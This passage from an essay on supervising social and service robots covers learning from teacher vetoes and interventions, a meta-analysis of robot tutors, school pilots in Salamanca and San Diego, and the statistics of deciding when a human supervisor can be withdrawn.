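A second trial of the same approach supports the idea that the number of proposals caused much of the trouble. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fitness instructor teaching a humanoid robot to coach people through a nine-week running program. Ten volunteers took part, and one dropped out. The study took place in a university gym that was closed to the public at the time.

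The robot did learn. When it ran by itself, its mix of actions closely matched the instructor's. It also gave significantly different mixes to two participants who the instructor thought needed different support. A comparison robot, which followed rules the instructor had helped to write, treated the same two people almost identically.

But the robot never learned when to do nothing. Without a limit, it made a suggestion every time its description of the situation updated, twice a second. The researchers had already limited it to one suggestion every 10 seconds to avoid swamping the instructor, and they raised the interval to 30 seconds for the final phase. The robot then completed 28 sessions without intervention. It had learned what to say and to whom, but much of its timing came from the interval the researchers had set.

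Winkle and colleagues suspect that the cause was partly that they hadn't represented doing nothing as a choice. This kind of robot learns from a refusal that one action was wrong in that situation, but not that silence would have been right, so it picks the next best thing to say.

In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues report that the supervisors in both the school and the gym were still rejecting many suggestions at the end of training, even though the robots then behaved acceptably on their own. They ask whether the supervisors would have judged those actions inappropriate if they had been unable to reject them. The fitness instructor partly answered this when he said that the robot's suggestions might differ from what he would have said, but that this didn't make them wrong. If a robot has 655 actions to choose from, a supervisor who rejects everything except her own first choice will keep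 rejecting its suggestions for a very long time.

### Robots that learn from being rescued

Research on robot arms is more encouraging about the number of corrections. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system in which the robot acts without asking and an operator takes over when the robot seems about to fail. After each round, the robot trains on the results. Interventions get half the total weight in training. The 15 robot actions before each intervention get none, because the operator took about two seconds to react, so the robot was probably already going wrong during those actions.

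Over three rounds, the percentage of robot actions that came from the operator fell on all four tasks, two in simulation and two with a real arm. In fitting gears onto shafts, the operator intervened often early on and very little by the third round. Liu and colleagues used this percentage to measure workload, and acknowledge that it is simplistic. The operator still had to watch constantly, and an employer would have to pay for that time, so the wage bill would have stayed the same. Each task also had only one operator, whose skill and caution could have affected the result.

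For people to watch robots less, the robots have to call for help, and someone has to decide which robot gets it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in *Fleet-DAgger*, using robots that share one control program, so that each correction helps all of them. Their best method usually sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to those that are unsure what to do, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the very start of training, it leaves stuck robots idle because an hour spent teaching a poor program is more useful than an hour spent restarting robots.

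They judged methods by return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × successes / (1 + time people spent helping)

In simulations with 100 robots, the method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The score measures the fleet's successes relative to human work, so it doubles if the robots succeed twice as often while people work as much as before. An 8.8-fold higher score therefore doesn't mean an 8.8-fold cut in supervision. The ten supervisors were computer programs, and the model assumed that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, which no human operator can do.

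When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing cubes, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A robot that learns from these inconsistent examples becomes uncertain which action to take and requests help, even though either would work. A robot tutor could have the same problem if the teacher training it sometimes said "well done" and sometimes "keep going" in identical situations.

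A 2024 follow-up to Sirius extended learning from interventions to fleets of robots. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) combined this learning with an automatic failure detector, so that nobody had to watch each robot all the time. The detector compares the current run with human demonstrations and raises an alarm when the run differs too much from even the closest one. The robot then joins a queue for the next free operator. It can also rewind to an earlier position while someone puts the objects back.

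Real robot arms running ARMADA poured marbles, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius on the same tasks. ARMADA started from a higher rate because rewinding takes human effort, so its larger drop doesn't mean it ended with less than half as many interventions as Sirius.

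The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, with failures and successes weighted equally, but it was about 80% for hanging the mug in another comparison in the same paper. Any failure the detector misses also lowers the intervention rate.

Yu and colleagues found that an operator supervising three towel-folding robots at once supplied more than twice as much correction data as with one robot in the same time. They count this as a gain because the robots learn faster, but it also makes the operator busier. A company that adds robots whenever the intervention rate falls could keep its operators just as busy indefinitely, although each would be looking after more robots.

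Some failures remained after all the retraining. The robot still misjudged how far the mug had turned or how deep its gripper was on the cup, because showing it better movements didn't improve its perception. The arithmetic tutor has a more serious form of this weakness, since a teacher's correction can make it worse even when the teacher is right. If a child correctly answers "twenty-four" but the robot hears "thirty-four", it offers a hint. When the teacher replaces the hint with praise, the robot stores the praise with "thirty-four" and learns to praise a wrong answer.

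The table compares how much human input each method needed and whom the robots met.

| Trial | Supervisors | Change in human input | People who met the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, Senft and colleagues | One psychology student | Roughly constant over 25 sessions | Schoolchildren, with two adults in the room |
| Gym coach, Winkle and colleagues | One fitness instructor | Many rejections even at the end of training | Volunteers in a closed gym |
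| Sirius, Liu and colleagues | One operator per task, always watching | Fell over three rounds | None outside the laboratory |
| Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues | Ten programs, then two people | More success per unit of help; small advantage with real robots | None outside the laboratory |
| ARMADA, Yu and colleagues | Operators who answer alarms | Fell by 23.3 points after two rounds of retraining | None outside the laboratory |

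Human input fell in Sirius and ARMADA, where the robot handled objects and anyone could see whether it had succeeded, but not in the school, where the robot dealt with children and the supervisor had to judge whether a remark was suitable. Two trials with one teacher and one instructor can't establish that social tasks are the cause. The supervision rules also differed, because the robot arms acted until somebody stepped in, while the robot tutor proposed every action to its teacher first.

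### What has to change besides the robot's skill

The logged minute gives a rough idea of how much the interface matters. If the teacher lets good proposals through by staying silent, then

inputs per minute = proposals per minute × share she rejects + actions she starts herself

When the robot makes eight proposals a minute, she rejects six and starts one action of her own, for a total of seven inputs. If the robot improved until six of its eight proposals were good, and she rejected only the bad ones, she would make three inputs. If she also vetoed half of the good ones out of habit, she would make six. Now suppose the robot doesn't improve but is limited to one proposal every 30 seconds, as in the gym. At the same rejection rate, she would make 2.5 inputs a minute. She might start more actions herself to fill the gaps, but limiting the robot's proposals could still save her more work than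 tripling the share of good ones.

A timer is a crude solution, since the right moment to encourage a child may come 5 seconds after the last one. Storing "wait" as an action the robot can learn would be better. The teacher should also be able to adjust how often the robot makes proposals, which is close to what Senft and colleagues recommend.

A more skilled robot won't save the teacher much work unless she comes to trust it when it deserves trust. After the lesson, when she has time to think, she could review a sample of her vetoes and mark the proposals she would now accept. This would show her how often she had been overcautious and let the software remove false refusals from its training data. The review should also include proposals she let through, because any she should have vetoed would bias the data toward too much trust.

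The robot also needs a rule for when it may act without approval. In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues leave that to the expert, who can switch the robot to autonomous operation when she is confident in it and take back control later. But SPARC's switch covered every action at once. After a week, a teacher might reasonably let the robot give encouragement on its own, since a misplaced "keep going" does little harm, but still want to approve any statement that a child's answer is wrong. Allowing autonomy for one type of action at a time would reduce her work before the robot was good at everything.

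A robot should give less weight to a teacher's silence when she isn't watching. In the gym study, Winkle and colleagues let unanswered suggestions go ahead but gave them a reward of zero, so the robot didn't treat the instructor's silence as praise. This keeps silence from distorting the training data, but it doesn't protect the person using the robot from a bad action. If the teacher is across the room helping another child, the robot tutor should hold any action she hasn't approved until she answers.

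## What a teacher adds besides catching failures

A school might still want a teacher beside a robot tutor that heard every child correctly and never gave a wrong answer. Robots seem to raise test scores most when they work alongside a teacher, although the evidence for this is quite uncertain. Even if a robot made fewer mistakes, teachers would still have to decide what it is for, take over when a child mentions something serious, and answer to parents for the result.

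### What the test scores compare

De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, collected 146 studies in which a physical robot taught people cognitive skills such as vocabulary, mathematics or handwriting. Of these, 78 studies, with 4,819 participants, had a control group. The analysis expresses each comparison as Cohen's d, which puts different tests on one scale:

d = (average score with the robot − average score in the control group) / standard deviation

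The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose it is 10 points on a vocabulary test, and a class with only a teacher averages 60. A d of 0.88 means that the class with the robot averages 68.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in that class does better than about 81% of the class with only a teacher. A d of −0.06 means an average of 59.4, a difference a teacher would hardly notice.

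| Comparison | Average d | Difference on the example test |
|---|---|---|
| Robot against no training | 0.75 | 7.5 points higher |
| Robot against a tablet or other screen | 0.20 | 2 points higher |
| Robot against a human teacher, all comparisons | 0.31 | 3.1 points higher |
| Robot assisting a teacher, against a teacher | 0.88 | 8.8 points higher |
| Robot replacing a teacher, against a teacher | −0.06 | 0.6 points lower |

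The overall figure of 0.31 against human teachers is not very informative because it averages two very different groups. The robot assisted a teacher in 18 comparisons and replaced the teacher in 27. If those numbers had been reversed, with the same average result in each group, the overall figure would have been 0.50.

The average of −0.06 means that robots working alone did about as well as teachers on these tests. A rough 95% range, based on the spread of the 27 results, runs from −0.22 to 0.10, so robots could be slightly worse or slightly better than teachers on average. De Winter and colleagues conclude that robots are "ineffective" as replacements. That is too harsh, because pupils in nearly all the studies learned something, and a robot whose pupils score as well as a teacher's has also taught them something.

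The analysis also does not show that robots help only when a teacher is present. In 59 of the 78 studies with control groups, no teacher accompanied the robot, and robots generally did better than the alternatives. Their advantage was largest when the alternative was no training, though the reported statistics imply that this average comes from only eight comparisons.

### Why 0.88 doesn't measure the teacher

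The co-teaching studies compare a teacher working with a robot to a teacher working alone, so they estimate what the robot adds. A school deciding whether to withdraw the teacher needs to know what the teacher adds, which requires comparing a robot working with a teacher to the same robot working alone. The analysis gives no average for that comparison, and subtracting −0.06 from 0.88 doesn't provide one, because the two figures come from different studies with different pupils and tests.

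The co-taught classes also had two resources, while the control classes had one. A human assistant or a set of tablets might have produced the same gain. The Iranian class with the robot Nima has this problem, because the novelty of having a robot might explain its higher score.

The design of the analysis adds further uncertainty. It gives every study equal weight, partly so that one with 995 people, who chatted briefly with a robot and answered three health questions, would not outweigh longer and more careful ones. That is reasonable, but equal weighting also lets a small, unreliable study count as much as a large one. The analysis also includes studies that assigned whole classes to the robot, and some in which participants chose their own group. If an enthusiastic teacher volunteers for the robot and a reluctant colleague teaches the control class, the difference between them will look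 like an effect of the robot.

If most of the co-teaching studies came from outside Europe, part of the 0.88 could reflect where researchers worked and how they reported their results. The average d was 0.53 outside Europe and 0.17 within it. De Winter and colleagues had a language model rate how positively each paper described its robot, and the most positive of the 146 papers was an Iranian co-teaching study with a d of 1.80. The regional gap remained after they adjusted for the type of control group, but they don't report adjusting for whether a teacher worked with the robot.

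The analysis accepts Wizard of Oz studies, so some of the robots that taught without a teacher probably had a hidden operator choosing their words. In one Dutch study, an assistant controlled the robot in real time, which made its replies slow. The −0.06 therefore probably depends partly on human operators, whom a school would not have if it bought an autonomous robot.

The search for studies ended in September 2024, so the analysis mostly predates robots that run on recent language models. Those robots might do better alone, particularly when children ask unexpected questions. But the tests would still cover only a small part of schooling. Much of the evidence comes from exercises such as learning letters, words or grammar, where it helps that a robot can repeat an exercise without tiring. In one study of sentence drills, a robot outperformed human teachers. The analysis leaves out motivation,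 anxiety and social skills, which parents also expect a teacher to look after.

### What teachers do while a robot teaches

According to de Winter and colleagues, a division of labor most likely explains the co-teaching result. The robot leads a quiz or a drill, which it can repeat without getting tired, while the teacher helps pupils with harder problems. The teacher also manages the class, answers unexpected questions and repairs the interaction when it breaks down.

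A teacher may also have to help pupils understand the robot. De Winter and colleagues cite a study from an under-resourced community school where the robot spoke with a Western accent and pupils had to rely on a human moderator to confirm what it meant. The robot may have pronounced every word as its designers intended, but the pupils still needed somebody who spoke as they did.

The teacher gains this time only while she isn't watching the robot. For a rough idea of what a school gains, we can use

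minutes freed = minutes the robot leads without her − minutes she spends preparing, fixing and correcting

Suppose the robot leads a 10-minute quiz in each of four lessons. The teacher spends 15 minutes loading the questions, 2 minutes per lesson starting the robot, and 7 minutes at the end of the day correcting its mistakes. The robot has freed 40 − 30 = 10 minutes of her time. If she also has to watch all four quizzes, she spends half an hour more than if she had led them herself. A robot that never failed would save her the 7 minutes of correction and all the watching, but somebody would still have to choose the questions.

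Neil Selwyn, a Monash University professor who has studied classroom technology for decades, told Voice of San Diego that AI tools give teachers more work, because teachers have to fix glitches, correct false statements and adjust the instructions. His claim is hard to check for robots, since published trials seldom record how much time this work takes. Researchers also usually set up and repair the robots themselves, so teachers in their studies do less of this work than teachers at a school with its own robot would.

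In one such trial, described in *Lessons from Teachers on Performing HRI Studies with Young Children in Schools* (Kory Westlund et al., 2016), an autonomous learning companion spent two months in three American preschool classrooms. The teachers had generally expected it to disrupt the class, but afterwards they said it hadn't, and they had plenty of ideas for using it. Those ideas are a contribution too, because the teachers knew which children needed extra practice and when there was time for it. The high-school trial in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* went further and had a robot connected to ChatGPT present new material to groups of students.

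A teacher's presence can also do some harm. Students in several studies felt less anxious with a robot because it didn't judge them, and one was comfortable practicing English with a robot because it was only a toy. With a teacher listening to every sentence, that student might have gone quiet again. For low-risk speaking practice, the teacher may do better to set the exercise, walk away and come back at the end.

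### The case against a robot in charge

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, made the best-known argument against full robot teachers in *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (2016). She worries that children could become attached to a robot and spend less time with people, which could harm their social development. Designing a robot to look as if it understands and cares about a child also involves some deception, since it does neither. And she doubts that robots should control children's behavior or make decisions about it.

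These objections don't depend on the robot making mistakes. The first two may even get stronger as robots improve, because a fluent robot lacks the interruptions and mishearings that keep reminding a child it is a machine.

NPR's *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (2026) describes students at an alternative school in Dayton, Ohio, who talk to Jordan, a chatbot without a body that presents itself as a discouraged teenager and asks them for advice. A sophomore, called K in the article, said he didn't really see it as an AI and compared it to texting somebody. He knew Jordan was a chatbot, so he hadn't been deceived about that, but he still described a relationship.

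K also said that Jordan had helped him. He had nobody to talk to at home, and advising the chatbot taught him to work through his own problems. This complicates Sharkey's objection, since a child with few people to talk to may lose little human contact to a machine and gain some comfort. We can't tell from one student's account whether that lasts, but it suggests that the adults should watch for changes in the child's other relationships, which a person checking Jordan's answers for errors would not see.

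Jordan also illustrates the worry about authority, because it grades students' replies for engagement and authenticity. A student who was guarded for good reason might get a low authenticity score. Even if the software had applied its criteria correctly, he could reasonably ask who had decided that a machine should judge his sincerity. An adult can explain such a decision, change it and take the blame for it. School staff could read Jordan's conversations, which the district hoped would help its therapists, so people were involved, though only after each conversation.

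To meet Sharkey's concerns, a school needs a teacher who talks to the pupils, makes the decisions about them and limits how much of the day they spend with the robot. An adult who only watches with a stop button would address few of those concerns. Such a supervisor can catch a bad remark by the robot but gives the children hardly any human contact.

The main reply to Sharkey is that a robot could offer teaching that children would otherwise not get, and she accepts this in limited circumstances. If a child has no teacher for a subject, the robot should be compared with no teaching, and robots do well in that comparison. But a tablet costs far less, and robots outperform screens by only a small margin. Belpaeme and Tanaka expected robots to be useful supplements to teachers but thought they might remain too expensive for widespread use in schools. Places that can't afford teachers can rarely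 afford robots, and the school where pupils struggled with the robot's accent was the sort of place the reply is about. The argument works better for a wealthy school that can't hire, say, a physics teacher, provided that some other adult still knows the pupils.

### Sally in Salamanca

The public school district in Salamanca, in rural western New York, planned to introduce a humanoid robot named Sally to high-school students in the fall of 2026. Manno (2026), in *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid*, reports that the district paid $57,590 for the robot and an AI teaching assistant that appeared on students' laptops as an avatar of Sally. The robot had silicone skin and could move its upper body but not walk. It would start in AI and robotics courses, and a teacher who lost her place in a lesson could ask it what came next.

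Andrew Kiguel, chief executive of the avatar's maker, Realbotix, demonstrated its safeguards by telling it that another student was bullying him and that he wanted revenge. The avatar responded with sympathetic words and advised him to tell a trusted adult at school, such as a teacher or counselor. A reporter who posed as a bullied student got much the same advice (Manno, 2026, *I Interviewed Realbotix's AI Teaching Assistant. Here's What Happened*).

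This is a good answer, but it is only advice, and it relies on a teacher being available. A child who has confided in a machine may feel that he has told somebody, and tell no one else. Kiguel said that references to suicide, self-harm and other flagged terms would alert administrators automatically, but he did not say whether bullying was one of those terms. The avatar was also meant to help with homework outside school hours, so an alert might arrive at eleven at night. If no one read it until morning, the child would get no help from the school overnight, even though the system had worked perfectly.

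Sally never reached a classroom. The Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026) reports that the district announced the pilot on July 10 and paused it two weeks later. Parents and teachers had objected for reasons including privacy, jobs and Realbotix's links to a maker of sex dolls, which the company says operates separately. *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (Manno, 2026) reports that the district announced the pause hours after a letter from the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa. The district said it was working through "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with her department. Rosa was also concerned about the effect that a humanoid robot might have in a high-school classroom.

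Public accounts of how Sally would handle data are hard to reconcile. Kiguel said that students would give the robot an identification code so it could use their learning data and continue the previous day's conversation. The district said that Sally would not collect personal information, record audio or video, or send data to Realbotix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). In the same article, Realbotix says that any information linked to a student would stay encrypted and under the district's control.

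They could all be right that Realbotix would not receive the data, but the robot can't continue yesterday's conversation with student 1234 unless some system has stored it. The district may have meant that the robot itself would store nothing, or it may not have counted a code number as personal information. The alerts raise the same question, because an administrator who reads one about self-harm has to know which student to find.

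The superintendent, Mark Beehler, also described a closed system with no connection to the internet. But WKBW's *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold* reports that Realbotix's announcement promised homework help around the clock, and students at home would need some kind of network to use it. Beehler may have meant only that Sally couldn't search the web.

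If the system keeps no record of what students say, a teacher can't check afterwards whether Sally gave a student bad advice. Transcripts would let the teacher check, but someone could misuse them, so the district has to protect students' privacy by deciding who else may read them. Having a teacher present during the conversation avoids most of this problem, but teachers can't be there when students do homework at night.

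The robot's role was also unclear. District officials told Rosa's department that Sally would not deliver classroom instruction, while a presentation to the school board called it a "tutoring platform". A teacher might let students ask a demonstration machine about circuit boards without listening closely, but she would need to know what a tutor had taught them before planning her next lesson. Beehler intended to judge the pilot mainly by feedback from students and teachers, which could show whether they liked Sally but not whether students learned more.

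The pilot was still on hold in early August, and no restart seems to have been reported since. Gould (2026) reports in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* that the union pointed out that no law had stopped the robot, and asked for statewide limits with "heightened protections" against humanoids. A bill on the New York State Senate website would ban schools from using humanoid robots in instructional settings, including to answer questions or help with classroom activities. That would prevent robots from replacing teachers, but also from assisting them, which is the arrangement with the best test results.

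### Ameca in San Diego

Altus Schools, a group of charter schools in San Diego, bought two Ameca humanoids from the British company Engineered Arts for $500,000 in total. The robots run on ChatGPT, and students meet them in centers where the schools offer individual help. Many of these students have fallen behind, and a disproportionate number are poor, homeless or disabled.

In a lesson that Voice of San Diego observed in June 2026, two middle-school students interviewed Ameca, which was playing the inventor Nikola Tesla. The robot cut off the first question, then answered too fast for them to take notes, and they had to ask it to repeat its introduction three more times. At the end, Cathryn Rambo, Altus's dean of academic studies, reminded them to check anything the robot told them. She called the lesson "clunky" and said she was trying it for the first time.

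If Ameca had listened patiently and spoken slowly, the students would have finished sooner with the same few facts about alternating current, which they could have copied from a book. To turn those facts into a lesson, someone would have to ask why alternating current won out, or have the students find a source that contradicted the robot. Rambo's reminder was a start on that. A robot could ask such questions too, but only if someone had decided that this was the purpose of the interview.

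Adults had also decided whom the robot could imitate. Engineered Arts had restricted impersonation because it could lead to unsuitable content, and loosened the restriction when Altus asked. Ameca could then play the rapper Tupac Shakur or former president Bill Clinton, though its instructions made it cautious about discussing Clinton's relationship with Monica Lewinsky. As Tupac, it described his songs in vague phrases about struggle and hope. The filter worked as intended, but a student who knew nothing else about Tupac would have come away with a bland idea of him. An adult who knows the subject can fill in what the filter removes, at a level that suits the student's age.

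According to Rambo, students are never alone with the robots, even though Altus had promised families one-on-one instruction. She also said that the robots don't record data and that the school has their memory erased after each interaction. If so, only the adult in the room can check what a robot said, and nobody can later find what that adult missed.

That adult has the hardest job when Ameca acts as a "wellness coach", one of its four personas. Wayne Holmes, a professor at University College London, called the idea of using a robot for mental health support frightening. Altus says it plans something milder, such as tips for students nervous about exams, and Rambo said the school would never put a student upset about an argument with a parent in front of a robot. Staff must therefore sort the problems beforehand. But a student who sits down to talk about an exam may mention after two minutes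 that she is afraid to go home with a bad grade. The adult has to be listening at that moment and know the student well enough to judge whether she means it.

Altus hopes that students who use the robots will score better on standardized tests, but it has no hard data yet. It has set no end date for the pilot. Staff ask students for three words to describe the robot before and after a session. The most common is "creepy", though some students no longer use it afterward. Holmes's complaint that there is no large-scale independent evidence seems fair, since the 78 controlled studies in the meta-analysis averaged only about 62 participants each.

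An adult is always present, so Altus saves no staff time during the sessions and pays for the robots on top of the adult's wages. Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, suggested spending the money on tutors or mentors instead. At an assumed $25 an hour, $500,000 would pay for 20,000 hours of tutoring. The robots might still be worth buying if they interest students in engineering, as Rambo hopes. Higher test scores alone, though, wouldn't show that the robots had caused them. Altus could test the robots' effect by having the same adult teach the same lesson to two randomly chosen groups, one with Ameca and the other with ChatGPT on a laptop.

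## How much evidence is needed before a supervisor is withdrawn

Some robots have worked in public for months or years with nobody watching them, and their records show that some robots rarely need help. These records are weaker evidence of safety, because a robot can run for a long time before it first does something harmful.

### What the longest deployments recorded

From 1998 to 2002, three robots guided visitors around two museums in Pittsburgh without a supervisor. *Robots in Exhibitions* (Nourbakhsh, 2002) describes how Carnegie Mellon researchers and a company called Mobot kept them running. Chips, the robot that served longest, worked in the dinosaur exhibits at the Carnegie Museum of Natural History for just under four years. When it had a problem, it sent a message to a pager.

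At first Chips called for help as soon as anything failed. Its developers then made it check the result of every task and, after a failure, reset the device and retry. For instance, if its battery voltage didn't rise after it plugged itself in, it backed away from the outlet and tried again. The robots eventually averaged 72 to 216 hours between failures. After two years they could also detect nearly all of their own failures, which probably did more to make a supervisor unnecessary.

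A larger deployment took place at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition of 2002, where 11 robots called Robox served 686,000 visitors. The software was still in testing when the exhibition opened, and Siegwart and colleagues (2003) report that the robots at first averaged less than an hour between failures. After four weeks the average was 8.6 hours, or about one problem per robot per day. Most of these problems were faults in the software that talked to visitors. The navigation system alone reached about 60 hours between failures.

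*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that patrolled a security company's office in England and guided visitors in an Austrian care home. The team aimed for long unbroken runs. In 2014, the robots made 36 runs averaging 28 hours each. After the team made the software more robust, the seven runs of 2015 averaged about 214 hours, including nights and charging. The longest lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding, and another ended because a decorator switched the robot off.

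The CoBots, which relied on passers-by to press elevator buttons, had a distance target instead. Four of them passed 1,000 kilometers in November 2014. Biswas and Veloso (2016) say in *The 1,000-km challenge* that they had set that target three years earlier. More recently, *AutoInspect* (2024) gave unusually detailed figures for a walking robot that inspected an industrial site. The robot is not a service robot in the sense used here, but few service robots have such a clear record.

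The newest deployments are far bigger, but their public figures are less useful. Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago's sidewalks in 2025 and reported a handful of safety incidents, according to The Spokesman-Review. Those figures don't show how often remote staff stepped in.

| Deployment | Duration | Distance | Interventions | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
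| Pittsburgh museum guides, 1998–2002 | Over 2,500 days of operation, three robots | Over 840 km | No total reported | 72–216 hours |
| Robox, 2002 | 159 days, 11 robots | 3,315 km | About one per robot per day after four weeks | 8.6 hours after four weeks |
| STRANDS, 2014–2015 | 104 days in four deployments | 116 km | 43 separate runs | 58 hours per run |
| CoBots, 2011–2014 | 1,280 hours of driving, four robots | 1,006 km | One by an operator every 8.1 km with the better positioning method | About 10 hours of driving |
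| AutoInspect (published 2024) | About six weeks, one robot | 13.6 km | 25, of which 12 were minor | 78 hours, leaving out the minor ones |
| Coco and Serve in Chicago, 2025 | One year | About 48,000 km | Not stated | Not stated |

The times in the last column aren't comparable, because the researchers counted different hours and different failures. The inspection robot's 78 hours is an average over about six weeks, during which it needed 13 interventions that were more than minor. But it spent only 13 hours of those weeks on missions, which works out to about one such intervention per working hour.

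In STRANDS, a run ended only if the robot failed beyond recovery or needed an expert it hadn't asked for. Help from bystanders didn't end a run. When a robot's bumper touched something, a switch cut its motors, and it had to ask someone nearby to push it clear. The robots recovered this way 177 times during the 2015 deployments, nearly three times a day. Hawes and colleagues reasonably leave these recoveries out of their measure of robustness, since an office worker can push a robot without training. A care home that relied on residents with dementia to push the robot would need a different measure.

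### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a robot has run n sessions and harmed nobody. If it really causes harm in a proportion p of sessions, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we ask how large p can be before a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a period without harm can't rule out an average of three harms per period of that length.

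In the trial by Senft and colleagues, SPARC's robot tutor taught 25 children without a teacher to veto its actions. Even if none of those sessions harmed a child, the trial would not rule out a harm rate of up to 12% (3/25, by the rule of three, which is slightly too cautious for small samples; the exact figure is 11.3%). A robot that upset or misled 12% of its pupils would have about a 4% chance of completing 25 sessions without harming a child. In a school where 200 children each had one session a week, it would harm 24 of them weekly on average.

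Even if a delivery fleet covers a million miles without seriously injuring anyone, the upper limit on its injury rate is still 3 serious injuries per million miles. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each travel 10 miles a day covers 3.65 million miles a year, so that record would not rule out about 11 serious injuries a year.

After one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, because if 4.7 failures were expected on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one or none. Coco said that its Chicago robot's collision with a bus shelter was the first with such a structure in more than a million miles. That is consistent with a rate of up to about 4.7 per million miles, though the best single estimate is one per million or slightly less. Both rates cover only collisions with such structures, not how often the robots trip pedestrians or stop on railroad tracks.

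Siegwart and colleagues never observed a Robox robot causing a dangerous situation in 13,313 hours of operation, although visitors provoked some collisions. Under the rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one dangerous situation every 4,400 hours, or one every 53 days for 11 robots working the exhibition's hours. A museum running a similar fleet all year could not rule out about seven a year on this evidence.

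### How the required record grows

Turning the rule around gives the length of record a school needs:

clean sessions needed = 3 / highest acceptable rate

The table assumes one robot that gives four sessions a day for 180 school days a year.

| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 sessions | 30 | 8 school days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 school days |
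| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 417 years |

A school can therefore check for itself whether the robot often gives confusing hints, but not whether it very occasionally does something terrible. A manufacturer with 1,000 tutoring robots in schools could collect 300,000 sessions in 75 school days if the robots ran the same software and the schools reported what went wrong. If one harm occurred during those sessions, the number needed would rise to about 474,000.

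Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires roughly a hundred deaths.

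A small robot at walking pace should kill far fewer people per mile than a car, so the tolerable rate is lower and demonstrating it takes even more miles. Delivery companies won't collect that much evidence before launching a service, so they have to make rare harms less likely by design and deliberately test the situations that could cause them. Robox, for example, had foam bumpers and touch-sensitive plates, so a collision with a visitor was usually just a nuisance.

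Deliberate tests can provide evidence faster than ordinary driving. Suppose a child steps directly in front of a delivery robot once every 1,000 miles. An operator can push a child-sized dummy into the robot's path 300 times in a week. If the robot stops every time, it probably fails in no more than 1% of such encounters, so it would hit a child at most once in 100,000 miles. Supporting the same claim through ordinary driving would take 300,000 miles without a collision. The test result depends on the dummy behaving like a child and on the estimate of how often children step out, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test.

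### Failures the supervisor prevented

A record collected under supervision measures the robot and the supervisor together. Suppose a robot tutor runs 1,000 sessions in which no child comes to harm, but the teacher steps in 12 times to stop something harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm with the teacher present is 3 per 1,000 sessions. Without the teacher, the robot would have caused 12 harms in those sessions, and the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 19 per 1,000.

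The decision to withdraw the teacher should therefore depend on how many interventions were needed. Counting every intervention would underrate the robot, because a cautious teacher blocks many good suggestions, as SPARC's teacher did. Someone other than the teacher could watch recordings of the interventions and judge what would have happened without them. When reviewers disagree, the school should count the intervention as needed, at least if the possible harm was serious.

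This way of counting can also support withdrawing the teacher. If she makes no necessary interventions in 1,000 sessions, removing her will probably add no more than 3 harms per 1,000 sessions. That holds even if she was inattentive, because the failures she missed were already reaching the children.

However, an adult can prevent harm just by being there. Children in the Japanese mall were less likely to torment the robot near their parents, and a class may treat a robot tutor gently only while the teacher is watching. The record doesn't show these effects. The only way to measure them is to have the adult leave for short periods while someone watches on a camera, ready to step in.

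Supervisors can also cause failures. Robox robots most often lost track of their position because exhibition staff had pushed or turned them to clear a jam of visitors and robots. Visitors saw this and copied the staff. If the staff had been better trained, or absent, the robots might have failed less often.

### Updates, new places and quiet weeks

The rule of three assumes that every session is an independent trial of the same robot, but failures often come in groups. The inspection robot went 14 days without a serious intervention, even though it averaged one every 78 hours. If its failures had come at random, the chance of any particular fortnight passing without one would have been about 1.4%. A customer whose trial fell in those two weeks would have seen no serious interventions. *AutoInspect* attributes the grouping to hardware or configuration problems that kept causing failures until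 somebody fixed them.

One bug in that robot's positioning software appeared only after the robot had run for a long time and heat had slowed its processor. Any number of short tests on a cool robot would have missed it. For the same reason, 300 ten-minute sessions, each on a different morning, are poor evidence about a robot that will stay on all day.

Software updates are a harder problem, because strictly the count of sessions restarts at zero after each one. The STRANDS robots ran almost eight times as long after the team reworked their software, and a bad update could make as large a difference in the other direction. If a company has 20 robot tutors giving four sessions a day and updates them every month, it never gets more than about 1,600 sessions with one version. Even a month without any harm can't rule out a rate of one harm in about 530 sessions. The company can recover some of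 the lost evidence by running recordings of old sessions through the new software and checking every response that changed. But the child in a recording can't react to a new response, so the test covers only the first thing the robot says differently in each session.

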